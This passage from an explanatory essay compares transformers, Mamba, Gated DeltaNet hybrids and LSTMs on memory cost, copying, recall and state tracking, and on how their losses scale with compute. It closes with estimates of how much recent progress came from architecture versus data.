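or about 131 kB per token. A million tokens take 131 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on an H100, and a server needs a separate cache for each conversation. This example already includes a common saving, which is to let several query heads share one set of keys and values. If all 32 query heads had their own, the cache would be four times as large.

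The largest of the original Mamba models has 2.8 billion parameters and 64 layers, each with 5,120 channels. Each channel keeps 16 numbers in memory, so the whole memory is 5.2 million numbers, or about 10 MB, plus a small buffer for the last few tokens. Its size stays the same however long the text is. The transformer in the example would fill 10 MB in 80 tokens.

That comparison is a little unfair because the models differ in size. The 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model that Waleffe and colleagues trained stores 128 numbers for each of 8,192 channels in each of its 56 layers. This takes about 117 MB, the same as the transformer's cache for about 900 tokens. Below that length the transformer uses less memory, and at a million tokens it uses over a thousand times more.

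### What a fixed memory can't copy

A model with a fixed memory can't repeat arbitrarily long texts. A memory of M bits can be in at most 2^M states, and a vocabulary of D tokens allows D^L texts of length L. Once L is large enough that there are more texts than states, at least two texts must leave the memory in the same state. The model will then give the same output for both, so at least one of the copies will be wrong.

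*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a model with a fixed memory of M bits copies L random tokens from a vocabulary of D, its chance of an error is greater than 1 − 2^M/D^L. This quickly approaches certainty once the text is longer than the memory can store. The paper also proves that a transformer with only two layers can copy very long random texts almost without error. The transformer finds where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original text and outputs the token that came next there, though its cache has to grow with the text.

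In practice, however, Mamba fails on texts far shorter than the proof's limit. Its 10 MB memory is about 84 million bits, and a random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so in principle the memory could hold more than 5 million tokens. But when Jelassi and colleagues gave the pretrained 2.8-billion-parameter model texts to copy with the words in random order, it copied none of the 300-token texts correctly.

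Their other experiments suggest that the difficulty is in learning what to store. They trained small models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of letters, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. When models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens had to copy longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while a transformer with a specially designed position signal was nearly perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

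Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the query, which specifies the part to look up, came after the string. Moving the query before the string removed Mamba's disadvantage. It then got everything right, because it could ignore whatever didn't match. A transformer doesn't need the query first because it keeps the whole string.

### Does copying matter for ordinary language?

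Predicting ordinary text often requires copying from earlier text. If a report mentions an unusual surname on page 1, a model can predict it on page 3 only by recalling it. In *Zoology* (2023), Arora and colleagues pretrained 17 models to measure how much this recall matters. Their attention-free models combined convolutions with input-dependent gates, a design similar to Mamba, but did not include Mamba itself. The best of them trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity, and differences in recall accounted for 82% of the gap. On recall, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat an attention-free model with 1.4 billion.

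Jelassi and colleagues found something similar when they listed names and phone numbers in the prompt and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Yet the Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than transformers of the same size, so someone choosing by perplexity alone would have picked the wrong model for this task.

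### Keeping track of changes

State-tracking problems, in which a model has to apply a series of changes in the right order, are hard for both designs. Suppose five people each have a different coin, and a text describes a long series of trades in which Alice swaps with Carl, Carl swaps with Emma, and so on. To work out who has Alice's coin at the end, the model has to keep track of every swap that moves it. Similar problems arise when a model follows a chess game or works out the value of a variable in a program.

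An old-fashioned recurrent network can solve the coin problem with one layer, by updating its memory after each trade. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that S4 and Mamba lack this ability, assuming a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. Many people had expected state space models to have it because they also update a memory. Earlier work had shown the same result for transformers.

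The proof concerns how much work a network can do in sequence. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits this work however long the text is. Mamba can combine its linear updates in parallel, which makes it fast to train but leaves it with a similar limit. Such networks can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Tracking swaps among five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and is conjectured to be larger.

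The limitation can also be seen more directly in Mamba's update, which multiplies each number in the memory by its own factor and so never moves anything from one place to another. The product of these factors is also the same in any order, whereas the result of a series of trades depends on their order.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal trained models on a problem of this kind. A simple recurrent network learned it with one layer, while transformers, S4 and Mamba all failed to learn it with a fixed number of layers. The proof means that any given transformer will fail when the sequence of trades is long enough, and that adding layers only increases the length it can handle. It doesn't mean that a real transformer fails after three trades.

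### How written reasoning helps

These limits apply to a model that has to answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can list who has which coin after each trade, and each new line depends only on the previous line and the next trade. However, tracking a thousand trades this way takes about a thousand written steps.

Attention is well suited to this because the model has to find the right trade in the original text at every step. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that recall is important in the proofs that a model can perform any computation if it writes out enough steps. A Mamba model can also write out its reasoning, but it may have lost the 600th trade by the time its reasoning reaches that trade.

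*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that a hybrid of DeltaNet and attention can need fewer written steps than a standard transformer. Its limit for transformers doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

### Recurrent designs that can track changes

A recurrent layer can also overcome the limit without writing anything, if its update can move information around in memory as well as scale it. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), linear recurrent models that scale each number in memory separately are about as powerful as transformers, while those that mix the numbers in a way that depends on the token can be more powerful.

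The best-known example is Gated DeltaNet. This layer reads what the memory already returns for a key before storing a new value there, and then writes only the correction. In the original form, the correction can at most replace a and b in memory with their average, which loses information. Doubling the strength of the correction turns (a, b) into (b, a), the swap that the coin problem requires. RWKV-7 and PD-SSM are designs that gain the same ability in other ways.

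Merrill, Li and colleagues tested this with short programs that swap variables. Gated DeltaNet with the doubled correction was almost perfect at every length they tried, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. Without the doubling, Gated DeltaNet's accuracy after 128 updates was 22%, compared with 20% for guessing. The transformer was nearly perfect at looking up an entry in a long list, but Gated DeltaNet got worse as the list grew. Only the hybrid could do both in one task, tracking which entry a variable pointed to and then looking it up. Several well-known hybrids, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, use versions without the doubling, so they probably lack this advantage.

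Mamba-3 partly solves this problem. Its rotations are enough for parity, but they can't represent trades, because rotations in a plane give the same result in any order. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) proposes adding reflections, whose order matters.

### Comparisons at larger scale

Testing small models on artificial tasks can reveal a design's weaknesses, but not how much they matter in a large model trained on trillions of tokens. Waleffe and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2024. They trained a transformer, Mamba-2 and a hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens, and an earlier set of models on 1.1 trillion. The hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 MLP layers and only 4 attention layers. The benchmarks included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

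| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU after 1.1 trillion tokens | 46.3% | 29.2% | – |
| MMLU after 3.5 trillion tokens | 50.1% | 48.7% | 53.6% |
| Average of 12 tasks after 3.5 trillion tokens | 53.2% | 54.7% | 55.8% |

Mamba-2's poor early score on MMLU came more from the question format than from a lack of knowledge. When Waleffe and colleagues removed the lettered options and measured the probability the model gave each answer, Mamba-2 scored within about a point of the transformer. More training mostly fixed this problem, but Mamba-2 still struggled to look up numbers in a phone book. The transformer did this almost perfectly up to 4,096 tokens, the longest text it had trained on. Mamba-2 began to make mistakes after about 500 tokens, though its wrong answers often had several correct digits, as if it had stored the number only approximately.

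Four attention layers were enough to solve this. After further training on long texts, the hybrid looked up numbers without error in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. Waleffe and colleagues also predicted that it would generate text up to eight times faster than the transformer on long texts.

These results are more than two years old, and recurrent layers have improved since. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports a much larger set of comparisons, with 64 training runs using models of up to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Allen-Zhu gave Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and a simpler recurrent design called gated linear attention equal amounts of memory, and tuned the learning rate for every model, including the transformers.

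On standard benchmarks, almost every recurrent model matched or beat the ordinary transformer. With 8 billion parameters, the best version of Gated DeltaNet scored 64.0% on MMLU and the best transformer scored 62.4%. The large gap that Waleffe and colleagues had found at a similar amount of training was gone, although the data and model details also differed.

But the recurrent models were still worse at recall. Allen-Zhu gave each model five statements about when people were born, mixed with unrelated text from Wikipedia, and asked for one of the years. Without the extra text, every model was nearly perfect. With 2,000 tokens of it, both 8-billion-parameter transformers still got more than 97%, while the best recurrent model of that size got 68%. With 4,000 tokens, the best transformer got 95% and the best recurrent model got 50%. Five names and dates take up a tiny part of the recurrent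 models' memory, so Allen-Zhu also concludes that these models probably have trouble learning what to keep, rather than too little space to keep it.

This had been easy to miss because recurrent models often score close to 100% on a popular test that involves finding an inserted sentence in a long text, such as one announcing a "special magic number". Such a sentence is so out of place that a model can easily identify it as information to store, whereas a birth year looks like the text around it.

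Transformers did badly on a different question. Allen-Zhu told the models the birth years of three people and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The models then had to give the birth year of one of the second three without writing any steps. Most did no better than guessing (33%), and even the largest transformers got only about 50%. Some exploratory hybrids were no more reliable.

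Allen-Zhu also tested a component called a Canon layer, which adds a weighted sum of the current token and the three before it. Canon layers increase a transformer's parameters by about 0.1%. With them, the 8-billion-parameter transformer reached the same MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens, and gated linear attention caught up with Gated DeltaNet on the benchmark average. Much of the benefit of the more elaborate recurrent layers on these benchmarks may therefore come from mixing neighboring tokens, which a much simpler component can do.

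In an earlier study of models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, most of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Lahoti and colleagues tested Mamba-3 at about that scale, so its 2.2-point lead over the transformer needs confirmation in larger runs.

### The newest test of a hybrid

Merrill, Li and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI ran the largest recent comparison between a hybrid and a transformer. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, with Gated DeltaNet, including the doubled correction, and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% less compute and its MMLU score with 49% less, which are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2.

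The hybrid was also better with long texts. On RULER, a set of tests that involve finding and combining information, the hybrid scored 76.9% and the transformer 70.9% at 64,000 tokens when both used the same method to adapt to long texts. With a different method, the hybrid reached 85.0%. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer led 95.8% to 92.8%.

The hybrid replaced layers that used sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to the 4,096 tokens before it, so the comparison did not test recurrence against full attention. A transformer with full attention in every layer might do better on long texts, but it would take more compute to run. The team also made small changes to the training settings. In smaller experiments, with models of up to 1 billion parameters and the same data and settings, the hybrid still had lower loss.

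*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter hybrid predicted most tokens better than the transformer did, especially words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs. The transformer was competitive, and sometimes better, when the next token repeated earlier text or completed a structure that was already open.

It is less clear that the hybrid wins because it can track changes, since few MMLU questions involve anything like trading coins. Merrill, Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary text contains many small hidden tasks, and that a model that can learn more of them learns more from each token. Allen-Zhu's results suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of the gain. Gated DeltaNet normally includes a short convolution that mixes neighboring tokens, which an ordinary transformer lacks. Adding Canon layers to the transformer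 and repeating the comparison would help separate the two explanations.

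## Does the architecture change how much a model gains from more compute?

The Olmo hybrid's compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5 on web text comes from a comparison at 7 billion parameters, and the gain may differ for a model a thousand times larger. If it stays at 1.5, a competitor without the better architecture could make up the difference by buying 1.5 times as much compute. If it grows with scale, the competitor would fall further behind as budgets rise.

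### Shifting a curve and steepening it

No model can predict text perfectly, so some loss remains however much compute goes into training. Researchers call this the irreducible loss. The rest is the reducible loss, and the power law applies to this part:

loss = E + a × C^(−α)

Here E is the irreducible loss. On a graph with logarithmic axes, reducible loss falls along a straight line, and the exponent α sets the line's slope.

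To find the compute-equivalent gain, suppose an old design with constants a and α trains on compute C. A new design with constants a′ and α′ reaches the same reducible loss with compute C′, so

a × C^(−α) = a′ × C′^(−α′)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (a′/a)^(1/α′) × C^(α/α′)

The gain is C divided by C′:

gain = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1−α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale, though it can still be large. With an exponent of 0.10, a design that cuts reducible loss by 10% gives the same improvement as using 2.9 times the compute.

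If α′ is larger than α, the gain grows with C. For example, with invented exponents of α = 0.08 and α′ = 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies it by about 4. A gain of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP would become 8 at 10²³. With less compute, the gain would fall to 1 at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and in any smaller experiment the new design would look worse than the old one.

C in this formula is the old design's compute. A lab that has already switched will care more about how the gain grows with the new design's compute, and the exponent for that is α′/α − 1. In the example this exponent is 0.25, so a thousandfold increase in the lab's compute multiplies the gain by 5.6.

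### The transformer against the LSTM

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested most directly whether the transformer increased how much models gain from more compute. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

They trained three families of small models on the same kind of web text:

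- a modern transformer
- a "retro" transformer, with four parts of its recipe returned to roughly their 2017 form (the activation function, normalization, position signal and learning-rate schedule)
- an LSTM with a single layer.

The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. The researchers searched for the best learning rate at 11 sizes in each family, then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to each family's best results.

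The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. On the fitted curves, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early transformers is equivalent to a 352-fold increase in compute. Dividing compute differently between model size and training data, which is not an architectural change, adds a further factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale. Developers had followed advice from 2020 to spend most additional compute on larger models, until a 2022 study showed that they should increase model size and data equally. Mixture of experts and the newer components add a factor of 2.6, bringing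 the combined gain to a factor of about 3,360.

The component changes made little difference when the researchers reversed them one at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Normalizing before each layer's main operation rather than after it gave a gain of 1.87. Rotary embeddings gave 1.44 over the original position signal, a newer activation function gave 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

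Multiplying the separate gains from the four changes in the retro transformer gives 3.55, but the loss from reversing all four at once was only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that old parts work better together than one old part does in a modern design, just as a Model T engine might run worse in a new car than in a Model T. They estimate that all the gains that don't depend on scale total a factor of less than 10. The retro and modern transformers have such similar scaling exponents that a thousandfold increase in compute would increase the modern one's advantage by only about a third.

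### How reliable is the factor of 352?

The experiments are tiny, and a writer for Epoch AI's newsletter criticizes extrapolating from them. The writer notes that the LSTM runs in an earlier version of the study used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale the conclusion is about. The writer also points out that how much an improvement depends on scale might change at larger scales.

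Over such a distance, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger while holding the curve in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the gain.

The result is easier to believe at compute levels closer to those used in the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage at 2017 compute levels was a factor of about 77. They cite two earlier estimates for similar scales, one of 60 and one of 20 to 50.

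The comparison may also have disadvantaged the LSTM. Most of its settings came from a study published in 2017, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers. For example, the 2017 study recommended dropout, the random deletion of signals during training, but a small LSTM had a lower loss without it (5.9) than with it (6.5). Gundlach and colleagues caught that problem, but they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope.

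Two other choices may have held the LSTM back more as it grew. Its training procedure carried error signals back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could attend to 128. The LSTM also had one layer at every size, while the transformers became deeper as they became wider. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers and got worse results at every size they tried, but a model with billions of parameters might need more than one layer.

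Other choices favored the LSTM. The passages were only 128 tokens long, which left little room for attention's advantage in long-range recall. Measuring compute in FLOP also leaves out the LSTM's greatest practical weakness, that it leaves most of a modern chip idle during training. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2021 speech recognition study by Droppo and Elibol that gives the direction of the result some support, since it found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. The transformer therefore probably gained more from compute than the LSTM of its day, but 352 is a rough guess at how large that advantage was by 2023.

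### Studies that found the same slope

Before the transformer became popular, researchers had good reason to think that architecture didn't affect the slope. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017) used about 50 years of GPU time to measure how error falls as training data grows. For predicting words, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which have considerably different internal structures, both had exponents of about 0.066, within 1% of each other. For speech recognition, two quite different systems shared an exponent of 0.299. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better models shift the curve, and that they had yet to find anything that changed its slope.

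None of their models was a transformer. The language comparison was between two recurrent networks, and both speech systems used LSTM layers, although one also used attention.

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) came closer to answering this question in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*. They trained translation models of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million sentence pairs. One was a standard transformer, and another kept the transformer's encoder, which reads the source sentence, but used an LSTM to write the translation. The same exponent, 0.285, described how loss fell with more training data in both models.

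According to the constants Bansal and colleagues fitted, the model with the LSTM needs only about 8% more data to match the transformer when data is the limiting factor, however low the loss gets. They argue that developers can therefore choose between such designs for other reasons, such as speed, but they don't expect this to hold for every architecture. Half of their LSTM model was still a transformer, so the experiment could not show how a pure LSTM would scale.

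Image recognition provides a comparison at much larger scale. Convolutional networks, which combine information from small groups of neighboring pixels, dominated the field for almost a decade. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and treat them like tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the best-known vision transformer, reported that the model matched the performance of ResNets, a type of convolutional network, with two to four times less compute.

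In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues argued that many such comparisons had used outdated convolutional networks. They trained a stronger design from 2021, with its architecture unchanged, on about 4 billion labeled images. After 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU v4 chips and some further training, it classified 90.3% of images correctly on the standard ImageNet test. A published vision transformer had scored 90.2%, and Smith and colleagues estimate that training it on the same chips would have taken 120,000 core-hours.

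This comparison uses final results rather than fitted slopes, and the convolutional network had the advantage of being optimized for those chips. Still, it shows that an apparent advantage for transformers can disappear when the alternative gets as much compute and a good design. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and lets error signals pass through stably. The old LSTM may not meet those conditions, in which case their conclusion is compatible with a large gap between LSTMs and transformers.

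### A modern LSTM

The best evidence that recurrence itself doesn't reduce the gains from more compute comes from xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that developers can train in parallel. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a Llama-style transformer in 672 training runs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, and the largest run used 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, more than the 2023 budget to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate.

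xLSTM had lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget, but loss fell at almost the same rate for both as compute increased. Beck and colleagues fitted separate curves of loss against compute for different amounts of training data per parameter. The exponents were 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformer.

The transformer's slightly higher exponents are not good evidence that it would eventually catch up. Beck and colleagues fitted these curves to the total loss without subtracting the irreducible part. That part is a larger share of the total for a model with lower loss, so the model's total loss falls by a smaller percentage even when its reducible loss falls just as steeply. For the same reason, these exponents are not comparable with the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found.

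Beck and colleagues attribute the advantage to xLSTM's sequence layer, which needs less arithmetic than attention, so the same compute can train a larger model. The best xLSTMs and transformers of the same size reach nearly the same loss. The advantage grows with longer training texts, because attention then takes up more of the transformer's compute. A lab that lengthens its training texts as it scales up could therefore see a growing gain from xLSTM, even if the two architectures' slopes are identical at any fixed length.

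The transformer in this study may have been at a disadvantage, because both designs used a training recipe from an earlier xLSTM model. Several of the researchers also work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM. But such a disadvantage could hide a difference in slope only if it grew with scale.

So recurrence may not be why the LSTM scaled poorly in the small experiments. The xLSTM has a different memory, and its layers alternate with MLP layers in a deep stack, as attention layers do in a transformer. Any of these differences could have made it scale better than the LSTM.

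### A theory of fixed slopes

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a reason why slopes might be hard to change. They divide reducible loss into three parts, each with its own cause and its own exponent:

- Incomplete training contributes a part that falls with the cube root of training time. They attribute this to softmax, which also produces the next-token probabilities and makes progress slow once the model is confident.
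- Limited width contributes a part that halves when the model's vectors become twice as long. A model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.
- Limited depth contributes a part that halves when the number of layers doubles, because many layers do similar work and average out each other's errors.

When a developer chooses the best model size for each compute budget, these parts combine into a reducible loss that falls as C^(−1/6). On this theory, a new architecture or optimizer usually changes the constants but not the exponents. Liu and Gore expect this of mixture of experts, for example.

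The theory fitted published results from three families of models, but all three were transformers. The paper proposing it presents it as a hypothesis and discusses a rival view in which the exponents come from patterns in the data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) gives the rival view some support, reporting that changing the input data strongly affected the exponent.

The theory gives another reason to be cautious about very small experiments. Liu and Gore think a different law, more sensitive to the data, applies early in training, before the model becomes confident in its predictions. Differences in slope between models with a few million parameters might therefore not last. Nobody has tested this by training ordinary LSTMs at the scale of the xLSTM study.

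### Studies that found different slopes

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, 2022) trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They fitted straight lines to measure how quickly each design improved with size and compute, both in pretraining loss and in accuracy on language tasks after further training. The table gives the slopes for six of the designs. A higher slope means faster improvement.

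| Design | How it differs from a plain transformer | Slope for loss | Slope for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | – | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Universal Transformer | Reuses the same layer several times | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| GLU-Transformer | Adds gates to the MLP layers | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Lightweight convolution | Mixes nearby tokens instead of using attention | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | Uses a learned mixing step instead of attention when reading | 0.32 | −0.03 |
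| Performer | Approximates attention with less computation | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Each slope is roughly how much the loss fell for each tenfold increase in the arithmetic needed to run the model once (0.54 for the plain transformer), not an exponent. This measure favors designs that start with a high loss, because their loss has further to fall. The Performer had the highest loss of any design at the smallest size and still improved slowly, so its result is worse than it looks. Between its second-largest and largest versions, its score on the pretraining measure improved by 2.7%, while the plain transformer's improved by 8.4% over the same step.

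The plain transformer had the steepest slope but not always the best results. A variant with a more elaborate output layer had lower loss at every size, but its lead shrank from 0.10 at the smallest size to 0.04 at the largest. Tay and colleagues conclude that comparing designs at only one size can lead to the wrong choice, and that it is risky to drastically change attention in an expensive training run.

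Tay and colleagues also found that models with the same loss can differ in ability. An MLP-Mixer with 2.9 billion parameters and a plain transformer with 738 million both reached a loss of 1.61. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the transformer scored 78.3 and the MLP-Mixer 58.9. The researchers think that some of these tests require a model to compare different parts of its input, which is difficult without attention.

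The study has weaknesses. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones didn't get the additional data that a well-planned run would have given them. Each line is based on only a few model sizes, and Tay and colleagues warn against trusting the largest mixture-of-experts model because they scaled it poorly. The training set-up closely followed that of T5, a family of transformers, so it may have suited the plain transformer best.

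The slope also differs between architectures outside language. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's comparison of networks that predict the forces between atoms. Some have the symmetries of physical space built in, so rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces with it. With the same data and task, the exponents for data, model size and compute all depended on the architecture.

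### Which results conflict?

Many of these findings can be true together because the studies increased different things. Hestness and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues increased the data, while Gundlach and colleagues increased the compute. In a common scaling law, reducible loss has one part that falls with the number of parameters, with exponent p, and another that falls with the amount of data, with exponent q. If a developer divides compute between the two in the best way, reducible loss falls with compute at an exponent of

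pq/(p + q)

The 2022 study that corrected the balance between model size and data found p = 0.34 and q = 0.28, which gives a compute exponent of 0.154. A design that learned from additional data just as well but gained less from additional parameters, with p = 0.20, would have a compute exponent of only 0.117. Two designs can therefore have the same slope for data but different slopes for compute.

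The studies also compared different designs, so their results don't conflict. Hestness and colleagues found that two recurrent networks scale alike, but both could still scale worse than a transformer. In the image studies, a transformer can beat an old ResNet and still only tie with a better convolutional network.

The evidence on components is mostly consistent. Tay and colleagues found that adding gates to the MLP layers slightly lowered the slope, while Gundlach and colleagues found a slightly higher exponent for a modern transformer that included such gates. We would expect small differences in opposite directions if gating had no real effect on the slope.

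Results conflict more for designs that need less computation than full attention. In both the Performer and xLSTM, computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the Performer scaled badly while xLSTM scaled as well as the transformer. The simplest explanation is that xLSTM is a better design. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which other designs of this type scaled about as well as transformers. But each study used a training recipe developed for the design that did better, and nobody has compared the Performer and xLSTM in the same test.

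The LSTM result conflicts with the general claim that architecture never changes the slope, which Hestness and colleagues suggested based on the evidence available in 2017. The Performer result also counts against that claim. Nearly all the language results fit a weaker claim, that designs developed to work well at scale have similar slopes and differ mostly by constant factors. A poor design can have a much flatter curve. No study here shows a new architecture with a clearly steeper curve for language than a well-tuned transformer's.

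### Progress depends on the baseline

If some improvements depend on scale, the measured speed of progress depends on which old design researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all have the same design. Only the compute increases, by about 4.1 times a year, the historical rate for notable models.

Measured against an LSTM, the compute-equivalent gain of these models grows by about 63% a year, even though nobody in the example has invented anything since the series began. It grows because each new model is larger and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale. An equally correct calculation, measured against a transformer without mixture of experts, gives a gain of 2 every year, so the growth rate is zero.

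The 63% describes how quickly a developer who had stayed with the LSTM would fall behind. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it takes about four years to grow 352-fold. If the extrapolation is right, a field that had kept the LSTM of 2017 would have been about four years behind early transformers in pretraining loss by 2023. That assumes nobody would have improved the LSTM in the meantime, but xLSTM suggests somebody would have.

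The same figure would be misleading as a forecast of what better algorithms will add to today's models, because a lab that already uses transformers can't gain again from replacing LSTMs. If that lab's compute stopped growing and its recipe stayed the same, its progress would fall to zero, whichever baseline it was measured against.

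## How much of recent progress came from architecture, and how much from data and training?

When labs increase compute, they usually also revise the architecture, collect better data and add new stages of training, so it's unclear from the result alone which change made the model better. Researchers have tried to separate the causes by fitting statistical models to published results and by running small experiments.

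### Where the factor of 22,000 comes from

The factor of 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a factor of 22,000, or about 14.4 halvings, takes a little under ten years.

The estimate comes from existing models, not from new training runs. Ho and colleagues used each model's size, amount of training data and release date, and assumed that both parameters and data became more effective over time:

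effective parameters = N × e^(gt)

effective data = D × e^(ht)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, t is the time in years, and g and h are the growth rates to be estimated by the fit. If h is 0.5, for example, each token counts for 65% more than a token did a year earlier.

These two rates include the effect of everything that lowers loss without adding parameters or tokens, such as a new sequence layer, a better optimizer or cleaner text. Most of the gain appeared as more effective data, but that is weak evidence for better datasets, because an architecture that learns more from each token would also raise h. Ho also says in a 2026 review for Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters.

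The same review describes a criticism by Parker Whitfill that Ho calls potentially devastating. One of Ho's papers assumed that all labs have equally good software at any given time, which is false. If the labs with the most compute also have the best software, the fit will attribute some of the software's effect to compute and underestimate software progress. If labs with small budgets have the best software, the fit will overestimate it. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

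Other methods have problems too. One method is to pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair implies that training compute efficiency improves about 244-million-fold (5¹²) per year, which is implausible.

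The estimates of software progress in pretraining that Ho collected have error bars from about 1.1x to 300x per year. The 2024 study's central estimate is about 3x, and another study's is 16x. Ho's own best guess, which includes later training, is 10x per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. These figures all cover software as a whole, so even a precise one would not show how much of the progress came from architecture.

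### The case for data

Progress of 10 times per year would compound to a factor of a million over six years. Ho doubts that the algorithmic differences between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released about six years apart, could produce a gain that large. In the Epoch AI review, Ho attributes much of the gain to better data and credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view.

Millidge argues that developers used to train models on web pages with little selection, but now use carefully processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at particular skills. Qwen3, a 2025 family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on huge numbers of artificial math problems, programming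 exercises and multiple-choice questions.

Spending on data fits this account. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, shows how large the gain from data can be. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the original BERT, an early transformer from Google, with about 3% of its training compute. That is a compute-equivalent gain of more than 30, not counting the compute used to train BERT. A lab can use distillation to make a cheaper version of its best model, but it can't as easily use it to make a better one.

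The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 is also not a controlled experiment. Qwen3 was trained on more text as well as better text, so part of its advantage comes from scale. Some of its advantage may also be narrow, because training on practice questions that resemble a benchmark raises the score on that benchmark more than it raises general ability. Llama 2 may still be better at things that are rarely tested, such as recalling old forum threads.

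Another difficulty is that some of the studies Ho reviewed still found very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and artificial data. Better data is also a less natural explanation for the factor of 22,000 than for benchmark scores, because that factor is based on loss on text, and practice questions do less to lower loss than to raise test scores. An earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues attributed a factor of 6,930 to specific changes other than better data, which would leave only about 3.2 for data selection, tokenizers and smaller innovations. Their later total of 3,360 would leave about 6.5.

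Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new recipes on old and new datasets with the same compute, and predicted that the datasets would matter more than the recipes.

### Crossing recipes with datasets

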